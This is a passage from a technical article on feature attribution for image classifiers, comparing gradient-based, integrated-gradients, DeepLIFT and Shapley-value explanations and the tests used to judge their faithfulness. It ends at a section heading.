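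In a ResNet, however, Grad-CAM is closely related to Shapley values. After the last convolutional layer, the network only averages each channel and takes a weighted sum, so the logit is a linear function of the activations. Before Grad-CAM applies its final ReLU, its 49 scores add up to the logit minus its bias. They are also the cells' exact Shapley values when the baseline sets all the layer's activations to zero. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) uses Shapley values to interpret the whole family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. But the players in this game are cells in a late layer, and each has already received information from a large part of the photograph.

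### Small changes and differences from a baseline

Ancona and colleagues use a simple model of two investments to separate two kinds of explanation. The model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as

$$C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2.$$

Suppose the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The first contributes 105,000 dollars to the predicted capital and the second contributes 10,000, for a total of 115,000. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so they rank the second investment higher. The investor needs the derivatives to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to account for the 115,000 dollars.

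The gradient and SmoothGrad describe how the output responds to small changes near the image. Shapley values, DeepLIFT-SHAP, integrated gradients and expected gradients divide the difference between the output and a baseline output among the input features. Integrated gradients uses derivatives, as the gradient and SmoothGrad do, but its attributions add up to the difference from the baseline output, as they do in Shapley methods.

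This helps with saturation. For the earlier function $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$, both derivatives are zero at (1, 1). Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5, which is also its Shapley value.

Scores that must sum to the change in output from a baseline can mislead when the question is about a small change and the baseline is far away. Suppose a model predicts the benefit of a drug as $d(10-d)$, where $d$ is the dose. At a dose of 6 the predicted benefit is 24, and every method with local accuracy gives the dose a score of +24 against a baseline of zero. But the derivative is −2, so a doctor who raised the dose slightly because of the positive score would reduce the predicted benefit.

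Gradient×input can fail at both tasks. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$. At $x=9.99$, the output and the gradient×input score are both zero. At $x=10.01$, the output is 0.01, but gradient×input gives $x$ a score of 10.01 and the bias a score of −10. For this second input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give $x$ a score of 0.01 against a baseline of zero.

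### When the scores agree

The following table compares the scores of two features on five simple functions, always with a baseline of zero:

| Function | Input | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1+3x_2$ | (1, 1) | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| $x_1^2+x_2$ | (3, 1) | 18, 1 | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |
| $x_1x_2$ | (2, 3) | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ | (3, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
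| $x_1x_2^2$ | (1, 1) | 1, 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

All three methods agree on linear functions, because the derivative is the same everywhere and a feature's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition. For sums of one-feature functions, such as the one in the second row, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature the whole change in its own function. Gradient×input does not, because it extends the slope at the input back to zero.

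The agreement on products is less obvious. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove it for a product of any number of different features. At the point $\alpha$ on the line, every feature has the value $(1-\alpha)b_i+\alpha x_i$. Multiplying these out gives one term for each coalition $S$ of the other features, with the weight $\alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{n-1-|S|}$. Integrating the weight gives

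$$\int_0^1\alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{n-1-|S|}\,d\alpha=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!},$$

which is exactly the weight in the Shapley formula. By linearity, the two methods also agree on any sum of such products.

In ReLU networks without bias terms, gradient×input gives the same scores as integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Multiplying such a network's input by a positive number $\alpha$ also multiplies every activation and the output by $\alpha$. The derivatives are therefore the same all along the line from zero to the input, so their average equals the derivative at the input. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule also gives these scores.

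Hesse and colleagues extend the result to functions that satisfy $f(\alpha x)=\alpha^k f(x)$ for some $k\ge1$, for which integrated gradients is gradient×input divided by $k$. In the table, $k$ is 2 for $x_1x_2$ and 3 for $x_1x_2^2$. They remove the biases from networks to get $k=1$, which lets them explain the networks in a single pass, and report that this reduces accuracy surprisingly little. However, an explanation of the network without biases may not apply to the original network.

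None of this makes the scores Shapley values. For example, a network without biases can compute the minimum of two numbers, and the gradient-style methods then give all the credit to the smaller one, as the table shows. Sundararajan and Najmi also use this function to contrast the methods, but they give the Shapley values for the input (5, 1) as 2.5 and −1.5, when the correct values are 1/2 each.

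### Nearly linear networks

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, ask how far a method can stray from gradient×input if it satisfies three axioms. These are completeness for a fixed baseline, linearity, and sensitivity, which here means that a feature the model ignores always gets zero. The argument starts from a Taylor expansion around any point $x_0$, which splits $f$ into a constant, a linear part and a remainder $R$. The three axioms completely determine the scores for the constant and the linear part, so

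$$\phi(x,f)=\nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-b)+\phi(x,R),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. With $x_0=x$ and a zero baseline, the first term is gradient×input. All such methods therefore agree on a linear model, and on a curved one they can differ only in how they divide the remainder.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also bound the second term. They assume that the $d$ features lie between 0 and 1 and that the method is stable, meaning that changing the model's output by at most $\delta$ everywhere changes the vector of scores by at most $L\delta$. The second term then has length at most $LdM/2$, where $M$ is the greatest curvature of $f$, measured by its second derivatives.

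This guarantee is weak for photographs. $L$ is at least 2, because if a function depends on only one feature and rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, that feature must get a score of 2. The bound is therefore at least $dM$, which is 150,528 times the curvature $M$ for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Integrated gradients also fails the stability condition, because a low but steep ripple in the model can shift a lot of credit from one feature to another while hardly changing the output. A direct argument gives a better bound. The gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, so its average along the line differs from its value at the image by at most $M\lVert x-b\rVert/2$. For the same photograph, this is at most $194M$.

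A ReLU network has no second derivatives at its kinks, so Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the network slightly and letting the smoothing shrink to zero. As it shrinks, however, the curvature at each kink grows without limit, and so does the bound. They also suggest that known flaws of gradient×input, such as highlighting edges, may carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms, but the theorem supports this only for nearly linear models. On the saturated unit, gradient×input assigns zero to both features, while every method that satisfies completeness must divide a total of 1 between them.

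### A product with a square

The last row of the table shows how integrated gradients and Shapley values differ. The function is $ab^2$, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output stays at 0 until both features are present, so whichever is added second gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2.

Integrated gradients follows the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $b^2=\alpha^2$ and the derivative with respect to $b$ is $2ab=2\alpha^2$, so the scores are

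$$\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\frac13,\qquad\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\frac23.$$

The feature $b$ gets twice as much because it appears twice in the product. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this by expanding the network's output around the baseline into a sum of products of powers. Shapley values divide each product equally among its features, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to their exponents. In one of the paper's examples, the squared change in an eye is multiplied by the changes in a nose and a mouth. The Shapley rule gives each part 1/3, while integrated gradients gives 1/2 to the eye and 1/4 to each of the others.

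Deng and colleagues also propose three principles for a faithful attribution. It must assign each feature's independent effect entirely to that feature, assign each joint effect only to the features involved, and leave no part of a joint effect unassigned. Both methods satisfy all three, so these principles are no basis for preferring one to the other.

### The link to Aumann and Shapley

Integrated gradients derives from the Shapley value. In the 1970s, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to affect the outcome alone. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by dividing each feature's change from baseline to input into $m$ equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. Adding the steps in a random order traces a path from the baseline to the input, and as $m$ grows, nearly all such paths stay close to the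 straight line between them. If the function is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps therefore approaches its integrated gradients score.

We can follow this for $ab^2$. A step in $a$ is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $m$ of the steps in $b$ before it. Averaging over these cases gives $a$ a total share of

$$\frac{2m+1}{6m}.$$

An ordinary Shapley value switches each feature on all at once, whereas integrated gradients increases all the features together. The two methods can therefore give a feature different credit. Take f(x, y) = xy², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The Shapley value of x is 1/2, but integrated gradients gives it 1/3. Splitting each feature into equal steps and averaging over every order of those steps closes the gap. The credit for x is 1/2 with one step, 5/12 with two, 0.35 with ten and 1/3 in the limit.

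The choice between Shapley values and integrated gradients depends partly on whether an input can be changed by degrees, as a pixel's brightness can but a letter in a DNA sequence cannot. It also depends on the intermediate inputs each method gives the network. With a black baseline, integrated gradients uses darker versions of the photograph, which look more natural than the spliced images used for exact Shapley values. With another photograph as the baseline, it uses blends that look like double exposures, and it is less clear that these are more natural than the spliced images.

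### Demand monotonicity and proportionality

Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorems for single-baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients differ in one axiom. The Shapley theorem uses demand monotonicity, while the integrated gradients theorem uses proportionality.

Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Integrated gradients violates this requirement on the minimum of two numbers. With a baseline of zero and the second number fixed at 1, raising the first from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers its integrated gradients score from 0.9 to 0, because it is no longer the smaller number. Its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

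Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated gradients gives scores of 180 and 36, which are in the required ratio of 5 to 1. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, which are not in that ratio.

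Proportionality seems right for interchangeable quantities, such as the same drug taken in two tablets. Demand monotonicity matters more when people act on the scores. If a loan applicant's income rises and their chance of approval has not fallen, they would be puzzled to see the score for income drop. Neither argument settles which property to prefer when the inputs are pixels.

### The place of DeepLIFT-SHAP

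Despite its name, DeepLIFT-SHAP uses a rule, Rescale, that is closer to integrated gradients than to Shapley values. For a single unit applied to a weighted sum, Rescale and integrated gradients both divide the change in the unit's output among the inputs in proportion to the change in each input's weighted term. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that this is true at every layer, so DeepLIFT with Rescale is integrated gradients applied one layer at a time.

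In a network with one hidden layer of such units and a linear output, integrated gradients and Rescale agree exactly, because integrated gradients is linear and can be calculated unit by unit. For the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1)$, both give attributions of 4/3 and 2/3. DeepLIFT's attributions can therefore match integrated gradients exactly even when they differ from the Shapley values they are meant to approximate.

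With more layers, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can differ, because average derivatives do not obey the chain rule. But Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially for simple models. The approximation failed on recurrent networks whose gates multiply activations together, where the version of DeepLIFT they tested also loses local accuracy. With a set of baselines, the corresponding gradient-style method is expected gradients.

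### How much the explanations differ in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. Twenty-one said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable, so they looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs.

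Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on tabular data, text and images. For images, they explained ResNet-18's predictions on 1,449 photographs and measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored regions of the image, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored pixels.

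These two numbers do not show that Shapley methods are more reliable than gradient-style ones. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear model to the outputs on masked images, and they ranked a few regions taken from hand-drawn outlines. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked tens of thousands of pixels and measured different things, since only integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by each pixel's change from the baseline, which can reverse the sign of a score. But the other pairs of gradient-style methods also disagreed strongly on pixels, so noise probably contributed too. The study did not compare a Shapley method with a gradient-style one on the same image features.

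The results on criminal records are easier to interpret. The data had seven features, so Krishna and colleagues could calculate exact Shapley values from all 128 coalitions. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient×input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. We would expect this division, because the first pair measures the effect of small changes and the second measures differences from a baseline.

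Results on text were less consistent. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient-style methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or Kernel SHAP. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), by contrast, found that on its language models, pairs that included integrated gradients or gradient×input agreed least, while LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to which methods will agree on another.

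Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, included both Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, the versions based on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They trained two language models, a recurrent network (BiLSTM) and a small transformer (DistilBERT), on five data sets and explained 500 test examples from each. Their measure was Kendall's correlation $\tau$, which compares the order of every pair of words. Without ties, two rankings put a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs in the same order. The averages over the five data sets were:

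| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |

On the transformer, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP put only about 55% of word pairs in the same order, when unrelated rankings would average 50%. A reader who knows only that both are called SHAP might expect them to give the same explanation.

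The disagreement probably has several causes. Even closely related methods, such as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, had a correlation of only about 0.5 on the transformer, so the choice of baselines and random sampling may account for much of the disagreement. DistilBERT also contains attention and layer normalisation, which DeepLIFT's rules handle badly. Finally, Kendall's correlation counts every pair of words equally, so two methods that agree on the few important words can still score poorly if they order the unimportant ones differently.

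Neely, Schouten and colleagues argue in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) that researchers should stop using agreement between methods to judge an explanation. Several different rankings may describe a model equally well, and without a known correct answer, a correlation shows only how similar two rankings are. Two methods can also agree because they share a flaw. On a saturated unit, for example, the gradient and gradient×input both assign zero importance to each feature.

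Practitioners often settle disagreements by reputation. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for the criminal-records model. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and gradient×input 7%. Many gave reasons such as a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and about as many chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements at work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them.

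### Matching the method to the question

It makes more sense to choose a method based on what the user wants to know. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers.

| What the user wants to know | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How the logit would respond to a slight change in each pixel | Gradient, or SmoothGrad if the map is noisy | Can be zero at saturated units |
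| Roughly where the evidence for a class lies | Grad-CAM | Coarse, and hides negative evidence |
| What accounts for the difference from one particular image | Integrated gradients | Depends on the images between the two |
| What accounts for the difference from photographs in general | DeepLIFT-SHAP or expected gradients | Errors between layers, or sampling noise |
| What each region adds on average when regions appear in random order | Sampled Shapley values | Needs thousands of runs |

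Shapley-style and gradient-style methods can take similar amounts of computation. *AGOP as Explanation* describes SHAP as needing more computation than gradient-based methods, but this refers to the version that runs the network on many altered inputs. DeepLIFT-SHAP with 50 baselines takes the equivalent of 100 forward and 100 backward passes, the same as integrated gradients with 100 points and one baseline. Integrated gradients with 100 points for each of 50 baselines would take 5,000 passes in each direction, which is why expected gradients samples the points instead. A plain gradient takes one pass in each direction and SmoothGrad commonly takes 50, so both are practical for large collections of images.

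If two maps of the same photograph disagree, it helps to remove accidental differences first. Both methods should explain the same logit and use the same baselines, if they use any. Pixel scores should be summed over the same regions, because noise in single pixels can hide agreement about a larger area, such as a dog's head. Using more samples, or more points on the line between baseline and input, shows whether random error or a coarse approximation is responsible. For DeepLIFT-SHAP and integrated gradients, the user should also check that the scores add up to the logit for the photograph minus the average logit for the baselines.

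Any remaining disagreement can be informative. If a region has a large integrated gradients score but a gradient near zero, the network may have saturated, so slightly more of the same evidence would barely change the output. If integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values differ, the features probably interact differently when they change gradually than when they change all at once. Running the network on the region alone, on the rest of the photograph alone, and on versions with the region partly faded towards the baseline would help show which explanation fits.

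## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Local accuracy fixes the sum of an attribution's scores but not how that sum is divided among the input features, so the division must be tested separately. Researchers call an attribution faithful if its scores reflect what the network uses. Most tests alter either the image or the network and check whether the scores fit the result.

### Turning an eight into a three

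In the digit test described earlier, Shrikumar and colleagues erased up to 20% of an eight's pixels to turn it into a three or a six. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule did best. Across 1,000 images, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input, which the researchers took as a sign that saturation is uncommon on these digits.

Lundberg and Lee repeated the change from eight to three on the same network with 20 random images. They compared the original DeepLIFT, a newer version designed to be closer to Shapley values, Kernel SHAP, and a version of LIME altered to score single pixels. They report that estimates closer to Shapley values performed better, which favours Kernel SHAP and the newer DeepLIFT over the other two.

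This is weak evidence for Shapley values because the test used only twenty images and the methods explained different quantities. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised form of the layer before the softmax, while Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the model's output. The test also erases pixels by turning them black, so it can remove strokes but cannot check the scores of empty areas, which are already black and may also count as evidence for a digit.

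### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records the output after each step. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define its result as the average output over $L$ steps:

$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}f(x\text{ without its }k\text{ top-ranked pixels}).$$

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and averages the network's output over the removal steps. A low average is good, because removing important pixels should lower the output quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high average is good.

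Even a correct map need not get the best result on both. Suppose the "dog" logit rises by 10 if at least one ear is visible and by 4 if the collar is visible. The exact Shapley values are 5 for each ear and 4 for the collar. Three possible rankings give these results:

| Ranking | Output after each removal | Average | Output after each insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear, right ear, collar | 14, 4, 0 | 6.0 | 10, 10, 14 | 11.3 |
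| Left ear, collar, right ear | 14, 10, 0 | 8.0 | 10, 14, 14 | 12.7 |
| Collar, left ear, right ear | 10, 10, 0 | 6.7 | 4, 14, 14 | 10.7 |

The first ranking follows the Shapley values and does best on the deletion test, but the second does best on the insertion test because it doesn't waste a step on the second ear. If the deletion test stopped after one removal, the third ranking would look best. Tests often stop early because images look less realistic as more pixels are removed. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels.

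Both curves depend only on the ranking of the pixels. Doubling the score of every ear pixel would not change either curve if those pixels already came first. Sensitivity-n also tests the sizes of the scores. It removes random sets of $n$ pixels and calculates the correlation between each set's total score and the fall in the output. But when features interact, no list of scores can match the fall for every set. In the dog example, removing one ear changes nothing and removing both lowers the logit by 10. With the exact Shapley values, the correlation is −1 for single features and +1 for pairs.

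Sensitivity-n is also very noisy on large photographs when it uses only 100 random sets of pixels. Gevaert and colleagues got a much clearer signal by removing segments of the image instead of single pixels.

They applied these and other tests to 14 attribution methods on eight image data sets, with 256 images from each. Most tests correlated only weakly with one another. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on roughly 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the test, but the difference was small on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images. Averaging over many baselines therefore does not always improve attributions, at least by these measures. MNIST's handwritten digits have a natural blank background, which may be why a single baseline was enough.

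### How the fill colour affects the ranking

Removing a pixel means filling it with something, and the fill can decide which method wins. As in the earlier test on loan applicants, this is easiest to see in a linear model, $f(x)=c+\sum_i w_ix_i$. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $b_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i-b_i),$$

which is exactly the pixel's score under DeepLIFT, integrated gradients or Shapley values with the baseline $b$. A test that fills pixels with black therefore gives the best possible result to attributions computed against black.

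Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that different fills favour different methods even in this simple case. With a zero fill, gradient×input and integrated gradients are among the best methods. If the test adds random noise to each pixel, the expected change depends only on the weight $w_i$, which is the gradient. Consider two pixels with weights 1 and 3 and brightnesses 0.9 and 0.1. Turning them black lowers the output by 0.9 and 0.3 respectively, so the first pixel matters more. But shifting the second pixel's brightness by a given amount changes the output three times as much as shifting the first's by the same amount.

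Picard and colleagues conclude that ranking pixels by their gradient is optimal with noise. This holds if the noise darkens pixels, but the noise they define brightens them. Brightening a pixel raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the best order is the reverse.

In a comparison of more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using 11 different fills for the deleted pixels, the deletion rankings varied widely with the fill. Gevaert and colleagues found that deletion scores with different fills were highly correlated (0.87 between the mean colour and a blur), but they calculated these correlations across images, separately for each method, and then averaged them. Their result means that an image with a low score under one fill tends to have a low score under another, but the ranking of the methods can still change.

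Using the same values for the baseline and the fill is sometimes reasonable. A map computed against black is meant to explain the difference from black, so filling with black is a fair way to check it. The test becomes circular when it is used to compare maps with different baselines, as in the test on older men by Chen and colleagues.

### How far better metrics can help

Insertion rankings changed much less with the fill than deletion rankings did, but Picard and colleagues' explanation gives little reason to think that insertion is more reliable. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network treated as very unlike its training data, while most of the deletion score came from more natural images. The insertion test starts with a blank image, so it rewards methods that quickly produce something the network recognises.

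A good fill should remove information without creating an unnatural image, and none of the standard fills did both well. Filling the gaps with a generative model can restore the deleted evidence. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will replace the deleted snow with more snow.

Picard and colleagues instead optimise one fill image for each network, searching for an image that sets all the inputs to the last layer to zero, so that only the biases determine the logits. This image achieved a better compromise than the standard fills, but it cannot make the test neutral, because the linear argument holds for any fill. Attributions that used this image as their baseline would have the same advantage that attributions against black have now.

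*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a metric of the same name that addresses a different bias. The paper shows that the usual deletion test is unsuitable for gradients. On linear models, the gradient scored little better than random numbers on this test, even though it describes the effect of a small change perfectly.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and a gradient of +2, and the test replaces it with the average brightness of 0.5. The output of a linear model rises by 0.6, as the gradient predicts, but a deletion test counts the rise as an error because the output is supposed to fall. The new metric multiplies each change in the output by the sign of the attribution and the sign of the change in the pixel. All three are positive here, so the product is positive and the metric counts the gradient's prediction as correct.

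Iselborn and colleagues tested 4,744 explanations on credit records and photographs of skin lesions, varying the settings of seven methods. DeepLIFT-SHAP and integrated gradients did better on the usual test, while gradient-style methods did better on the directed version. On the linear credit model, DeepLIFT-SHAP often did worse than random scores under the directed version. This is unsurprising because scores that explain a difference from a baseline need not predict the effect of small changes.

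The directed version is less reliable for images. With 20 steps on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each step replaces about 2,500 pixels. Some become brighter and some darker, so a single sign describes the step poorly. The problem of unnatural images also remains. Better metrics can match the test to the question, but none of them ranks all methods fairly.

### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (Remove And Retrain) in 2018 to try to solve the problem of unnatural images. ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new network could not find elsewhere.

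Gevaert and colleagues object that ROAR tests the data instead of the original network. If the original network recognises dogs by one ear and the retrained network can use the other, accuracy stays high even though the map was right. The shape of the filled area can also reveal the answer, as when the grey patch covering an eight is itself shaped like an eight. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding which pixels are informative than to explaining an existing network. It also takes much more computation than a deletion test, since each level of removal requires training a new network.

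### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a test that changes the network and keeps the image fixed. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the map at each stage with the original. A map that stays the same cannot explain what the network has learned. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

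The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector that uses no network. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the failure, since an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the label "bird".

Integrated gradients and gradient×input gave mixed results. After randomisation, their maps still showed the object's outline, and the rankings of the absolute scores remained similar. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With a black baseline, both methods give the black pixels in an image of a digit a score of zero whatever the weights are, so this pattern in the absolute scores comes from the image, while the signs depend on the network.

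### Methods that ignore later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the randomisation test to a larger group of methods that, like DeepLIFT, change the rules of the backward pass. The group included several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn. For most of these methods, the map hardly changed when the weights in the later layers were randomised, and it was almost the same for a randomly chosen class as for the correct one. DeepLIFT was the only method in the group to pass.

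The cause is easiest to see in methods that pass back only positive contributions. Suppose there are two classes, and the explanation for each class starts with a score of 1 on a different unit. Every layer passes two-thirds of a unit's score to the unit directly below it and one-third to the other unit. After three layers, the scores on the two units are 0.52 and 0.48 in one explanation, and 0.48 and 0.52 in the other. After ten layers, the two explanations are practically identical.

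Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a long product of non-negative matrices behaves in this way. It approaches a matrix of the form $c\gamma^{\mathsf T}$, and multiplying that by any vector $v$ gives

$$c\,\gamma^{\mathsf T}v=(\gamma^{\mathsf T}v)\,c,$$

so the later layers can change only the scale or sign of the map, never its pattern.

DeepLIFT responds to every layer of the network because positive and negative contributions can affect each other as they pass through a layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, the altered version lost this property. They did not test DeepLIFT-SHAP, but it runs the same backward pass for each baseline and averages the results, so the finding should carry over. The finding does not show that the attributions are accurate, because a method can respond to every layer and still divide the output badly among the inputs.

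### What the randomisation test can decide

Later work has narrowed what the randomisation test can show. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the implementation by Adebayo and colleagues that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. The conclusion about the later layers still held after the bug was fixed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and the label depended on only one of them, both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test.

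Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noise gets an excellent score on these checks. The usual measure of similarity between two maps contains their covariance, which is zero on average for unrelated random numbers. A method that returned new random numbers each time would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the network's weights. This helps explain why noisy gradient maps score so well.

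A randomised network may also keep much of its original behaviour. In a residual network, skip connections carry information past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones, so a faithful attribution map should have stayed similar. Even without skip connections, features that the early layers filter out remain irrelevant after the later layers change.

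Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test that replaced the highest-scoring patches with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients. This does not refute Sixt and colleagues, because most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, and a map that outlines it can give the right patches high scores even if the map would look the same for any class.

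The randomisation test is still useful for rejecting maps that do not respond to the network, but Binder and colleagues conclude that it should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Signed scores should also keep their signs, because for methods such as integrated gradients, comparing absolute values can hide most of the effect of randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still compares absolute values, following the original procedure.

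### Planting a known cause

Another approach is to build data in which the right answer is known. Shrikumar and colleagues did this with GATA1 and TAL1 binding sites. Their network had one output for GATA1 sites, one for TAL1 sites and one for both together. TAL1 sites should score highly for the TAL1 output and close to zero for the GATA1 output. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input failed this test because it gave TAL1 sites positive scores for the GATA1 output.

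For photographs, researchers can paste objects onto scenes, as in the test of GANMEX baselines. Gevaert and colleagues used a different method, which works on an existing network. They added an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the network's prediction, and measured how well the highest-scoring pixels overlapped with it:

$$\frac{|T\cap P|}{|T\cup P|},$$

where $P$ is the set of pixels in the patch and $T$ is an equally large set of top-ranked pixels. Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP did best. Both give smooth scores to whole regions, so they cover a solid patch more easily than methods that score every pixel separately.

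Planting a known cause in the data shows where the evidence should be, but usually not how large each score should be. The network may also have learned something else, such as the edge left around a pasted object. Before using the test, one should change the planted feature alone and confirm that the output changes. Even then, a method that works on a simple artificial task may not work on a network trained on real photographs.

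### Deliberate manipulation

All of these tests can miss deliberate manipulation. Several research groups have shown that small changes to an input can alter its attribution map while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. Others have changed the model instead, for example to make Grad-CAM produce a chosen map or to prevent LIME and SHAP from revealing a classifier's bias. These attacks are possible because a prediction at one input places few limits on the derivatives there or on the outputs for artificial inputs.

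The Max-Sensitivity test measures ordinary instability by adding small random changes to the image and recording the largest change in the attribution map. It is a poor defence against manipulation, because an attacker can choose a change that random sampling is unlikely to find. Stability also doesn't prove faithfulness, since a method that produces the same map for every image is perfectly stable. An auditor should therefore obtain the deployed model, choose the test images and baselines independently, and keep them secret from the model's developer until the audit ends.

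### A short test protocol

A few hundred images are usually enough to compare methods. Gevaert and colleagues recommend running a small pilot first, and used 64 images for theirs. The steps below start with the one that takes the least work.

1. Check the sum against each baseline. Discard the map if the gap is too large to be a rounding error.
2. Explain a different class, then randomise the last layer and explain the original class again. Compare signed scores, added up by region. Discard the map if it hardly changes when the logits change substantially.
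3. Remove regions in order of their scores, using the map's own baselines as the fill. Do the same with random rankings and with an edge detector. Discard the method's maps if they do no better than the random rankings across the images. If the edge detector does equally well, the test gives no evidence that the maps reflect more than outlines.
4. Repeat the removal with another fill, such as a blur. If the result reverses, limit any conclusion to the first comparison.
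5. On a few images, estimate the regions' Shapley values by sampling, with the same baselines. To compare like with like, randomise the order of the pixels and add up their scores. Discard a DeepLIFT-SHAP map as an estimate of Shapley values if its main regions have a different order or sign and sampling error cannot explain the difference.
6. Add slight noise to the image. Discard the map if its main regions change while the prediction stays the same.
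7. If an important decision depends on the method, train a similar network on data with a planted cause. Stop using the method for that purpose if it misses a cause that the network demonstrably uses.

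## What may be concluded from an attribution

A map can pass all of these tests and still lead a reader to a false conclusion. In the earlier dog example, the collar accounted for 4 of the 10 logit points. Readers usually want to know something else, such as what would happen if the collar were brighter or missing, or whether collars are what distinguishes dogs.

### Would more of the feature raise the output?

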